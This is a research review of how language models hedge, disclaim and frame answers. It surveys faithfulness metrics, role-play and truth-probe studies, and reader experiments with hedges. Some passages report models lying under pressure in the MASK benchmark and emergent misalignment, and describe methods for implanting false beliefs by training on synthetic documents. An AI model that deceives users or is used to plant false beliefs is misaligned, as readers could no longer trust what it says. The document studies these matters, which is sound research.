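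GPT-6 Astra's improvement in September suggests that disclaimer placement can get better. It guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and kept its accuracy, whereas a model that declined more questions at random would lose right answers along with wrong ones. But GPT-6 Astra may also have known more, and the extra right answers could have made up for some that it withheld. The improvement in placement could therefore be smaller than it looks.

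The main fault therefore seems to be that models put disclaimers on the wrong answers, although the evidence comes from separate tests of quite different behaviours. The number of disclaimers makes many errors unavoidable only when it is very low or very high. If 200 of the council's 1,000 answers are uncommitted, a model that adds a disclaimer to 1 per cent of answers must leave at least 190 of the uncommitted ones unmarked, and a model that adds one to 83 per cent must produce at least 630 needless disclaimers. At 26 per cent, a model could mark all 200 uncommitted answers with only 60 needless disclaimers, or it could miss all 200.

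## Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

Two ways of checking a model's hedges are easy to confuse. One tests whether hedged claims are false more often than plain ones, and the other tests whether the model's confidence in them is lower.

A hedge can be useful to the reader without matching the model's own confidence. Suppose a model has learned from an unreliable local history that the town hall opened in 1911, when it opened in 1921, and gives 1911 every time it is asked. If it writes "I'm really not sure, but I think it was 1911", the hedge may save the reader from a mistake, but it misrepresents the model, which shows no sign of doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, describe a similar case, in which a model has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels. They want hedges to match the model's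 own confidence, which it can in principle always report. A model that can't tell which of its claims are false could match the facts only by hedging everything equally.

### Scoring a single answer

Yona and colleagues score the wording and the confidence separately, each from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim on the wording alone, and a judge model estimates it. To estimate confidence, the researchers have the model answer the same question 20 more times, and the judge counts the answers that contradict the claim:

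confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / 20)

An answer's faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores over its n claims:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the judge gives "It probably opened in 1911" a decisiveness of 0.7, and 12 of the 20 extra answers give a different year. The model's confidence is then 0.4, so the gap is 0.3 and the answer scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A plain "It opened in 1911" has a decisiveness of 1, so its gap is 0.6 and it scores 0.4. If all 20 extra answers had given 1911, the plain version would score 1 and the hedged one 0.7.

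People interpret words like "probably" differently, so assigning each one a single number is a simplification. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead treats the confidence a phrase expresses as a distribution, and proposes a measure of faithfulness based on information theory.

### Why "maybe" scores well

To compare models, researchers have to average over many answers, but a simple average favours models that are usually confident. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 even if it never hedged. Yona and colleagues therefore also sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give every bin the same weight, so a handful of doubtful answers can count as much as hundreds of confident ones.

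They treat 0.5 as the baseline on this second measure, the score of a model that always speaks decisively or varies its decisiveness at random. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) likewise takes 0.5 to mean that a model's wording is independent of its confidence, and puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

The formula doesn't support such a low baseline. If confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and every answer has the same decisiveness d, then

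score = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

Speaking decisively every time (d = 1) scores 0.5. Saying "maybe" every time, at a decisiveness of 0.5, scores 0.75 because the middle of the scale is at most 0.5 from any confidence level. Choosing a random decisiveness between 0 and 1 scores 0.67. Random wording scores 0.5 only if the model switches between complete certainty and complete doubt.

| How the model words its answers | Score | Slope |
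|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 0.50 | 0 |
| At a random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always "maybe" | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plain above 50% confidence, "maybe" below | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exactly as confident as the model | 1 | 1 |

The measure therefore fails to detect boilerplate. A model that says "maybe" only when its confidence is below 50 per cent would help readers a lot, yet it scores no better than one that says "maybe" to everything. The formula penalises needless hedging in single answers, as the town hall example shows, but averaging hides the problem because a model that always hedges is never wrong by much.

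The slope in the last column would reveal this. It comes from the straight line that best predicts decisiveness from confidence, and it is zero for any model whose wording never changes. A correlation is less suitable because it is undefined for constant wording and can be perfect for a model whose decisiveness varies only between 0.90 and 0.95. Researchers could report the slope beside the score, along with the score that the best constant hedge would get on the same answers.

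Measures of whether hedges match the facts have a similar loophole. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives its confidence as 60 per cent after every answer has a calibration error of zero, but readers can't use that number to decide which answers to check.

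Even well-placed hedges can become monotonous. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, note that faithfulness measures don't penalise repeating the same hedge. This is one reason they train a model to report its confidence as a number and leave the wording to a separate step.

### Models with and without instructions to hedge

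Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. By default, the models never hedged, even when they gave different answers to the same question, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their wording matched their confidence. The match remained weak when they were told to hedge if uncertain, though the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works.

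The instructions to hedge sometimes changed the answer as well as its wording. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter without hedging. When the prompt included instructions and examples of hedging, it replied that the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". Comparing answers to the two prompts therefore doesn't always mean comparing the same claim with and without a hedge.

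In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, with 1,000 questions per dataset. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each dataset. A model that answered "maybe" to every question would score higher than all of these if its confidence were evenly spread.

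Some of the lowest scores probably result more from how the score is calculated than from how the models behave. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both score 0.00 on a dataset about hallucinations. For answers that make a single claim, the score can't fall below 0.2 if all ten bins contain answers, because when a model's confidence is near the middle of the scale, the confidence its wording expresses can differ from it by only about half the scale. Empty bins are therefore a likely cause of the zeros. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, describe this problem and reduce it by putting equal numbers of answers in each bin and covering only the range of confidence that the model uses.

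The same doubt applies to *MetaFaith*'s claim that methods for matching confidence to accuracy make hedges less faithful. With one such method, four models scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on every dataset, again below 0.2.

*MetaFaith*'s own remedy is a system prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, and gives examples of hedging language. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 versions of this prompt, to make sure that the result did not depend on one choice of words. They also tested prompts with only the examples. On PopQA, the average scores were:

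| | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples and self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Telling the model about its self-knowledge seems to help, but the examples alone account for half to three-quarters of the gain. The best scores are also only 0.75, about what a model would get by always saying "maybe". We can't tell from the scores whether the prompt taught the models to hedge the answers they were less sure of or moved all their wording towards the middle of the scale. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83 per cent of the time, but people can like an answer's wording without knowing how sure the model was.

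The researchers reported correlations between decisiveness and confidence for the simpler prompts. Only two of the 16 models showed a clear positive correlation, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and a version of Tulu 3 from early in its training (0.40). The other 14 fell between −0.22 and 0.23. These figures compare averages across datasets, so they show whether a model hedges more on subjects where it is less sure, but not whether it hedges the right answers within a subject.

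### Does a model have its own scale of hedges?

A model might use hedges consistently but give them unusual meanings. If it used "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 0.9, a human judge would call the hedge unfaithful, but a reader who knew the pattern could still infer the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such patterns in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence across all sentences containing it, again measuring confidence by agreement among samples.

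Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. "Perhaps" may therefore express a different level of confidence in an answer about law than in one about films.

The phrases also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence was between 8 and 29 per cent of the mean. For example, if a model's phrases averaged 0.7 and the standard deviation was 20 per cent of that, most of them would lie between about 0.56 and 0.84. The two Gemini 3 models had the smallest spread, 8 per cent, and also some of the smallest prediction errors. Those small errors are less impressive because a phrase's confidence is easy to predict when all phrases have nearly the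 same one.

Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across datasets. For Qwen3 32B, the rank correlation was 0.88. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and without it the correlation dropped to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it dropped from 0.86 to 0.39, while for the small Qwen3 1.7B it hardly changed. Much of the apparent scale is therefore the distinction between hedging and not hedging. Readers of these models can learn more from whether an answer has a hedge than from the difference between "likely" and "I believe".

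When Liu and Cohan used a prompt like the one from *MetaFaith* on four models, the phrases became harder to tell apart by the model's confidence. The spread fell from 29 to 13 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22 to 15 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This favours the less flattering explanation of the improved scores, though not conclusively. The prompt might also have led the models to use more synonyms, which would narrow the spread without making the hedges any worse.

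### Hedges across languages

Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with other signals of confidence in seven languages, using 23 versions of open models. They scored each signal mainly by whether it matched the correctness of the answers, so their results show more about how well hedges track accuracy than about how well they track the model's own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges, then the percentages that models stated. Some models expressed less than 25 per cent confidence in their choice among four options, although a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

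For open questions, hedges instead matched accuracy slightly better than token probabilities did, but both were very poor, with average errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for token probabilities. A right answer had a more confident hedge than a wrong one only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

Asking a model to describe its confidence may also make its token probabilities less well calibrated. The average calibration error of these probabilities was 0.11 when models only chose an option, and 0.28 when they also had to describe their confidence after seeing five examples. The examples may have caused some of the increase. One of them gives the correct answer that antihistamines treat allergies, followed by "with very little confidence". Such examples give a model little basis for matching its hedges to its own uncertainty.

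Whether a hedge is faithful also depends on who reads it. Native speakers of several languages rated how certain phrases sounded, after GPT-5 mini had written the phrases to express set levels of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the low-certainty phrases as more certain than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers rated the confident phrases as less certain. Hedges tuned to English readers could therefore convey more certainty than intended to Italian readers. English answers were the best calibrated overall, although the difference from French was not significant. Differences in accuracy between languages explained only part of the gap in calibration.

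### Sensing doubt and finding the words

A model could hedge badly because it has no usable estimate of its own confidence, or because it is bad at putting a known probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the second problem by giving nine models forecasts from an imaginary system on topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely an event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was.

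The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. Supplying the exact summary figures, so that the models had nothing to work out, didn't fix this. The researchers conclude that the problem is the wording itself. They also lowered a model's score for leaving some phrases unused. This could penalise a careful model, which might never choose "completely uncertain" because none of the forecasts was wholly uninformative. Even so, the experiment shows that a low faithfulness score needn't mean that a model can't gauge its own uncertainty.

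Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the source of the wording in the activations of three small models. They took the questions that a model answered with the most expressed doubt and those it answered with the least, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation (doubtful wording) − average activation (confident wording)

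The researchers scaled the direction r to length one and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered. Adding r made the wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more confident. This intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because it changes the model directly. A direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the question, so the model was already disposed to sound doubtful or confident before it began its answer.

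This direction controls how much doubt the model expresses, which only partly matches the model's confidence. Ji and colleagues measured confidence by grouping repeated answers by meaning and computing their entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. The correlation between this entropy and expressed doubt averaged between 0.28 and 0.34 in the three small models and 0.60 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

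These correlations may understate the link between hedging and confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has an entropy of zero, because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.05 on PopQA, where it declined 43 per cent of the questions, and 0.59 on TriviaQA, where it declined 5 per cent.

The researchers then used the dial to correct answers that looked like confident mistakes. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident false answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent on average. All false answers, hedged or not, fell to 25.7 per cent, so about two-thirds of the drop in confident false answers came from the model giving fewer false answers, and a third from it hedging them. Refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent, and correct answers fell by two percentage points. The dial seems to control willingness to answer as well as hedging.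 Hedged guesses were rare before the correction, so the dial may partly reflect the difference between answering and declining.

### Is agreement among samples a measure of belief?

Most of these findings rely on agreement among repeated answers as a measure of the model's confidence. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, like the one that always gives 1911, but this is weak evidence against the measure, since a model can be confident and wrong. A more serious problem arises if the agreement comes from something other than confidence, such as a habit of choosing option C or a leading question. Rephrasing the question and shuffling the options would catch many such cases.

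Answers can also vary without disagreeing. If one sample says that Barack Obama was born in "Honolulu, Hawaii" and another says "Hawaii", a method that requires each answer to imply the other will count two meanings. Ji and colleagues found that extra details in correct answers raised their entropy this way, and that their correction then sometimes made the model decline a question it had answered correctly. Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only contradictions, but a vague answer such as "Rents are a complex issue" contradicts almost nothing, so a model would appear fully confident in it.

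Confidence is also hard to measure in long answers, because the extra answers used for comparison often omit a claim without contradicting it. Suppose a model mentions the town hall's architect in one answer but in none of 20 extra answers. If only contradictions count, its confidence in the architect is 1. *MetaFaith* counts an omission as half a contradiction, which makes the confidence 0.5. The choice of rule therefore changes the result by half the scale, even though the model's answers are the same.

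Gani and colleagues show that estimates of confidence can vary widely with the method used for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence in its steps was 0.82 when estimated from its hidden states and token probabilities together, 0.61 from token probabilities alone, and 0.70 from agreement among ten continuations. The model got only 11 per cent of the questions right, so none of these averages should be read as the chance that its final answer was correct.

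Even which model was more faithful depended on the method. Averaged over five datasets, a small DeepSeek-R1 model beat QwQ-32B on the two methods that use token probabilities, by 0.77 to 0.73 and 0.78 to 0.76, but lost on the method that uses agreement among samples, by 0.66 to 0.67. The last difference is tiny, but a ranking that changes with the method is not a reliable guide to which model's hedges to trust.

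This problem affects some results more than others. The models that Yona and colleagues tested without instructions never hedged, so their wording couldn't have tracked changes in confidence, however confidence was measured. The claim that a prompt raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.75 is more vulnerable. It would be convincing if the same answers also showed a steeper slope between wording and confidence under at least two methods of measuring confidence.

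## Does a hypothetical frame reflect a difference in the model?

The faithfulness measure for hedges gives the wrong result for a hypothetical frame. Suppose a model writes, "As a thought experiment, imagine that the town bans lifts. Nobody would then build above four storeys." If it predicts the same consequence in 20 further answers, the measure rates it as fully confident and the opening phrase as needless. But those answers only show confidence about what would follow from a ban, and the model may be just as confident that the town will never ban lifts.

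Let A be the premise that the town bans lifts, and B the claim that nobody builds above four storeys:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

If the model gives B a 95 per cent chance under a ban, and the ban itself a 5 per cent chance, the first term is 0.0475. The total can be anywhere from about 5 to almost 100 per cent, depending on how likely the model thinks B is without a ban. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the model's overall confidence in B from its confidence within the hypothetical frame.

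Researchers need evidence other than the frame itself to tell whether it reflects a difference in the model. They can compare the framed text with the model's direct answers and choices, look for a difference in its activations, or check whether framed content changes its later answers.

### Removing the frame

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting lies that would also work for hypothetical frames. They give a model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement, and then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. If the answers agree with each other but contradict the first statement, they count that statement as a lie. Among ten well-known models of the time, the rate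 of lying ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

These rates don't apply to frames, because Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play and matters of opinion. But the model may have told some of the lies within a frame it never stated. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger, newer models generally find most MASK scenarios unconvincing. A model that thinks the request is a writing exercise may not intend to deceive anyone. Its press statement then differs from its direct answer for the same reason a persuasive essay does.

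*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested an explicit frame by telling a model to pretend that a false account was true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model went along with this when it answered ordinary questions, but did so much less when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained to accept false claims mostly kept them under similar pressure, except for the most implausible ones, so such an instruction does not by itself make a model back down. The pretending model therefore seems to have kept its ordinary answer available, as one would hope of a model that writes "as a thought experiment". However, the frame in this experiment came from the researchers rather than the model.

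A direct answer may also differ from what the model does. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between named values, and both ranked privacy 14th. When they had to choose actions in dilemmas, their choices put privacy first. The correlations between the two rankings were −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so the models' stated values were poor predictors of their choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that researchers more widely are moving towards studying choices for this reason. The choices were also more consistent than the statements, but the models were still picking options in a written dilemma. A model that took the dilemma for fiction might choose differently when handling somebody's real files.

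Choices a model makes while playing a role are less useful for this purpose. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares what an agent in character predicts it will do in a trust game with what it then does. This tests whether the character is coherent, so a model could pass by playing the role well, whatever it would do out of character.

### What activations show during role-play

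In the most direct study of this question, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They collected false claims that each character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They used a truth probe, scaled so that ordinary statements score 0 on average if false and 1 if true.

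After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. Yet its score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The researchers also had the model assert one of these beliefs and then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended 14 per cent of the false beliefs, compared with 65 per cent of true claims from the same era. It often gave up a belief while still talking like the character, so dropping the role doesn't fully explain the low figure.

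Other kinds of training had deeper effects:

| Training | Rise in truth score | False claims defended | Later reasoning uses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a character's outlook through a short constitution and self-descriptions. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training, here on bad medical advice. The last row is only roughly comparable because it involves different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. The contrast between the first two rows is more relevant to hypothetical frames. "Speaking as Darwin" would fairly describe the first model's answers, but it would understate how far the second model relies on Darwin's beliefs.

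Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes during role-play. They looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from false yes-or-no answers. To avoid just detecting which answer the model would give, they included examples in which an "opposite day" prompt had reversed its answers. They then replayed scripted conversations, including one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of that conversation, the direction classified false answers about chakras as factual and correct ones as false, but its classification of answers about basic science mostly didn't change.

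In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious. The readings shifted back and forth with the side the model was speaking for, which suggests that it was adapting to a role and that its views had not changed permanently. A reading taken while the model is playing a role therefore can't show what it would endorse outside that role.

Slocum and colleagues used a persuasive prompt to make a model accept a false claim. An ordinary truth probe usually classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Truth probes may therefore partly detect what is appropriate to say in a given context, so a shift during role-play is weak evidence that the model has become committed to the role's claims. The small shift that Sturgeon and colleagues found is more informative, because the model was performing the role fluently. They scored statements in the user's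 part of the conversation, but found similar results when they scored them in the model's own part.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested explicit fiction. The readings barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. The label "story" may have kept the content separate. But the model had finished the story and was answering questions as itself, whereas the role-play conversations prompted it to stay in role. To isolate the effect of a frame, researchers would need to present the same text under different frames. No study appears to have done this.

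*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closest to linking a model's own frame to its internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the prompt of the small model Qwen3-8B, inside a tag labelled "facts". When the model went along with a statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source, with phrases like "the provided facts state". This works like a frame because it attributes the claim to someone else. They also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more when the model processed text asserting the false statements than when the prompt contained no fact.

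They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the tag. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. The words for falsity also became about as rare as they were for true facts. The attribution and the internal signal thus both declined, as one would expect if the attribution had reflected a real difference. However, to get comparable readings, they had the original model process answers written by the trained one. They didn't check, answer by answer, whether the signal accompanied the original model's own attributions.

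### Do essays affect later answers?

Content inside a frame should also not influence what the model says afterwards. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested this in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) with essays about Vladimir Putin. GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays, 50 unfavourable ones, and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated, and that it should ignore the essay and rate its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales.

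The model's ratings moved towards the view in the essay it had just written. They were, on average, 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after an unfavourable one, and almost exactly at the mean after the control. Since a model's answers often vary little between samples, this could be a modest change on the seven-point scale. But the direction is clear, and it was the same in a second experiment with 900 conversations, where the shift was larger when the researchers told the model it could choose which essay to write than when they ordered it to write one.

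Lehr and colleagues took the effect of choice as a sign of something like a human sense of self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment in three versions, and in some conversations supplied the essay themselves. The ratings shifted regardless of whether the model or the user had provided the essay, so Cummins and colleagues attribute the effect to the text in the conversation. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, respond that new data invalidate this criticism, and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

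The disagreement about the self matters less for frames. Both teams found that an essay can shift later ratings towards its position, despite an instruction to disregard it. If the presence of the text causes this shift, ending the essay with "this does not reflect my view" may do little to reduce it, because the whole essay remains in the conversation. Neither team reports testing this.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured actions as well as statements. They had pairs of models argue opposite sides of moral and safety questions, and asked each model the same questions before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 per cent of cases and its chosen action in 41 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent, so measuring only its statements would have missed much of the change. These shifts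 can't all be due to the arguments a model was assigned, because its opponent was also trying to persuade it. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the questions with no argument in between.

The kind of conversation probably matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models' activations moved from those of their usual assistant character. The activations stayed within the normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model asked for an essay on building heights may therefore stay in its usual character, though the Putin results show that its opinions could still shift.

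### Training on text labelled as false

Researchers have also studied labels that a model reads during training, rather than ones it writes, to see whether a model that learns from a document marked as false will later repeat the document's claims as true.

Slocum and colleagues normally implant a false claim by training a model on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. In one variation, they began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, they also specified which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could easily identify the documents as false when asked, so they had understood the notice.

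One kind of label that did work was an instruction to pretend that false facts were true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a list of false facts and this instruction. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer stated the false facts as true. They suggest that training had changed a part of the model that handles role-play without affecting its ordinary truth-telling.

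A simpler explanation may be that a chat model told to pretend already gives the false answers, so training has little left to change. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, where the model isn't answering anyone, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The forum user gabeorosan ran informal experiments inspired by a 2026 paper on "negation neglect" and also found that plainly stating that a document was false had little effect on models. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding an expert's denial, significantly reduced how far the model came to treat it as true. This fits the idea that signs of falsehood work better on models when they are common in ordinary writing, but the post gives only a brief summary of the experiments.

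None of this shows that a model ignores its own frames, since learning from a labelled text is different from deciding to label one. It does matter when framed text later becomes training data. If a town's website publishes a model's essay on building heights and another developer trains on it, a note that the essay is a thought experiment may not stop the new model from learning the essay's claims as fact.

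### A protocol for "this does not reflect my view"

No direct test of this disavowal has been found, but researchers can combine the methods above into one. They would first ask the model for essays for and against the three-storey limit, each in a new conversation, and record how often it disavows each side. They would then ask for its view of the limit in further new conversations, because the Putin results suggest that writing an essay can distort the answer that follows.

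The direct question should be asked in several ways. "Should the town limit buildings to three storeys?" and "Should the town allow taller buildings?" call for opposite answers, so asking both reveals whether a model tends to say yes. The model should also be free to recommend something else or say it has no view.

Suppose the researchers use five wordings and collect 20 answers to each. A model that chose a side at random would give 17 or more matching answers to a particular wording only about once in 400 attempts. By comparison, it would give five matching answers to five single questions about once in 16. The results would bear on the two disavowals as follows:

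| Direct answers | Disavowal of the essay for the limit | Disavowal of the essay against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly against the limit in every wording | True | False |
| Mostly for the limit in every wording | False | True |
| Mostly for a different policy, such as five storeys in the centre only | True | True |
| For or against depending on the wording | Empty | Empty |
| Evenly split in every wording | Empty | Empty |
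| Mostly refusals | Unsettled | Unsettled |

"Empty" means that the model has no stable view for the essay to reflect or contradict. The disavowal is then literally true, but it misleads a councillor who takes it to mean that the model holds some other view. An even split doesn't by itself show that the model has no view, because a model that consistently explains that the case is balanced does have one, and neither one-sided essay reflects it.

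If a model firmly favours one side but disavows both essays, one of the disavowals is normally false. Both can be true if the model agrees with an essay's conclusion but not its arguments. For example, it might support the limit but reject the claim that a low block doesn't need a lift. The researchers should therefore also ask the model about each main premise separately, without the essay.

They should then ask the model for several zoning codes, without mentioning height in the request. If the model opposes the limit when asked but includes it in most of the codes, the disavowal matches its stated opinion but conflicts with what it drafts. A council that plans to use the model for drafting should give more weight to the codes. The same task is also useful when the model refuses to give an opinion, since a consistent choice of height would reveal a preference.

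Finally, the researchers should compare how often the model disavows essays on each side. If it firmly opposes the limit but disavows 95 per cent of the essays on each side, its disavowals of essays supporting the limit are true. But their likelihood ratio is 1, so a councillor can't use them to tell which side the model favours.

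## Do readers heed disclaimers, and do they learn to ignore them?

Even a disclaimer that accurately shows how far a model endorses its answer is useless to a reader who skips it. Readers can also react too strongly and reject sound answers along with doubtful ones. Ideally, a disclaimer makes them rely less on wrong answers while they keep using right ones. Most experiments measure this over a few minutes, whereas a person who uses a chatbot every day may see thousands of disclaimers in a year.

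### Hedges in single answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four questions. For some participants, half of these answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web.

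| | No AI | Plain answers only | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people were no more accurate than those without the AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

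The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of plain ones.

Extra care has a cost when the AI is right. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedging an answer lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent if the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent if the AI was wrong. If a is the share of questions the AI gets right, randomly placed hedges neither help nor harm when

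3.0 × a = 8.4 × (1 − a)

This gives a value of about 74 per cent for *a*, and the same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 57 per cent. Both thresholds are rough because they come from small differences with wide margins of error. But a model that is right nine times in ten is well above them, so hedging its answers at random would probably make readers less accurate. To help readers, such a model needs to hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong, which this experiment did not test.

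First-person hedges may also have affected how people treated answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect, with accuracy at 32.8 per cent. The first-person result is the opposite of the implied truth effect, in which labelling some headlines as false makes people believe the others more.

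Participants' explanations suggest a reason for the difference. About 21 per cent of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Readers who blame the AI rather than the question have a reason to doubt everything it produces. First-person hedges also reduced people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but impersonal ones did not. A developer that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they are more effective.

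A few participants suspected other motives. One thought the system hedged to "absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong. Van Elswyk distinguishes this kind of blame avoidance from real hedging.

Some hedges have much larger effects. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases, using 25 people per experiment:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
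|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With so few people, each one accounts for four percentage points, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that. If a model is 60 per cent confident and opens with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", nearly all of these readers would reject an answer that is probably right. In the medical experiment, a full paragraph with links to sources followed each hedge, which may explain why most people there still agreed with hedged answers.

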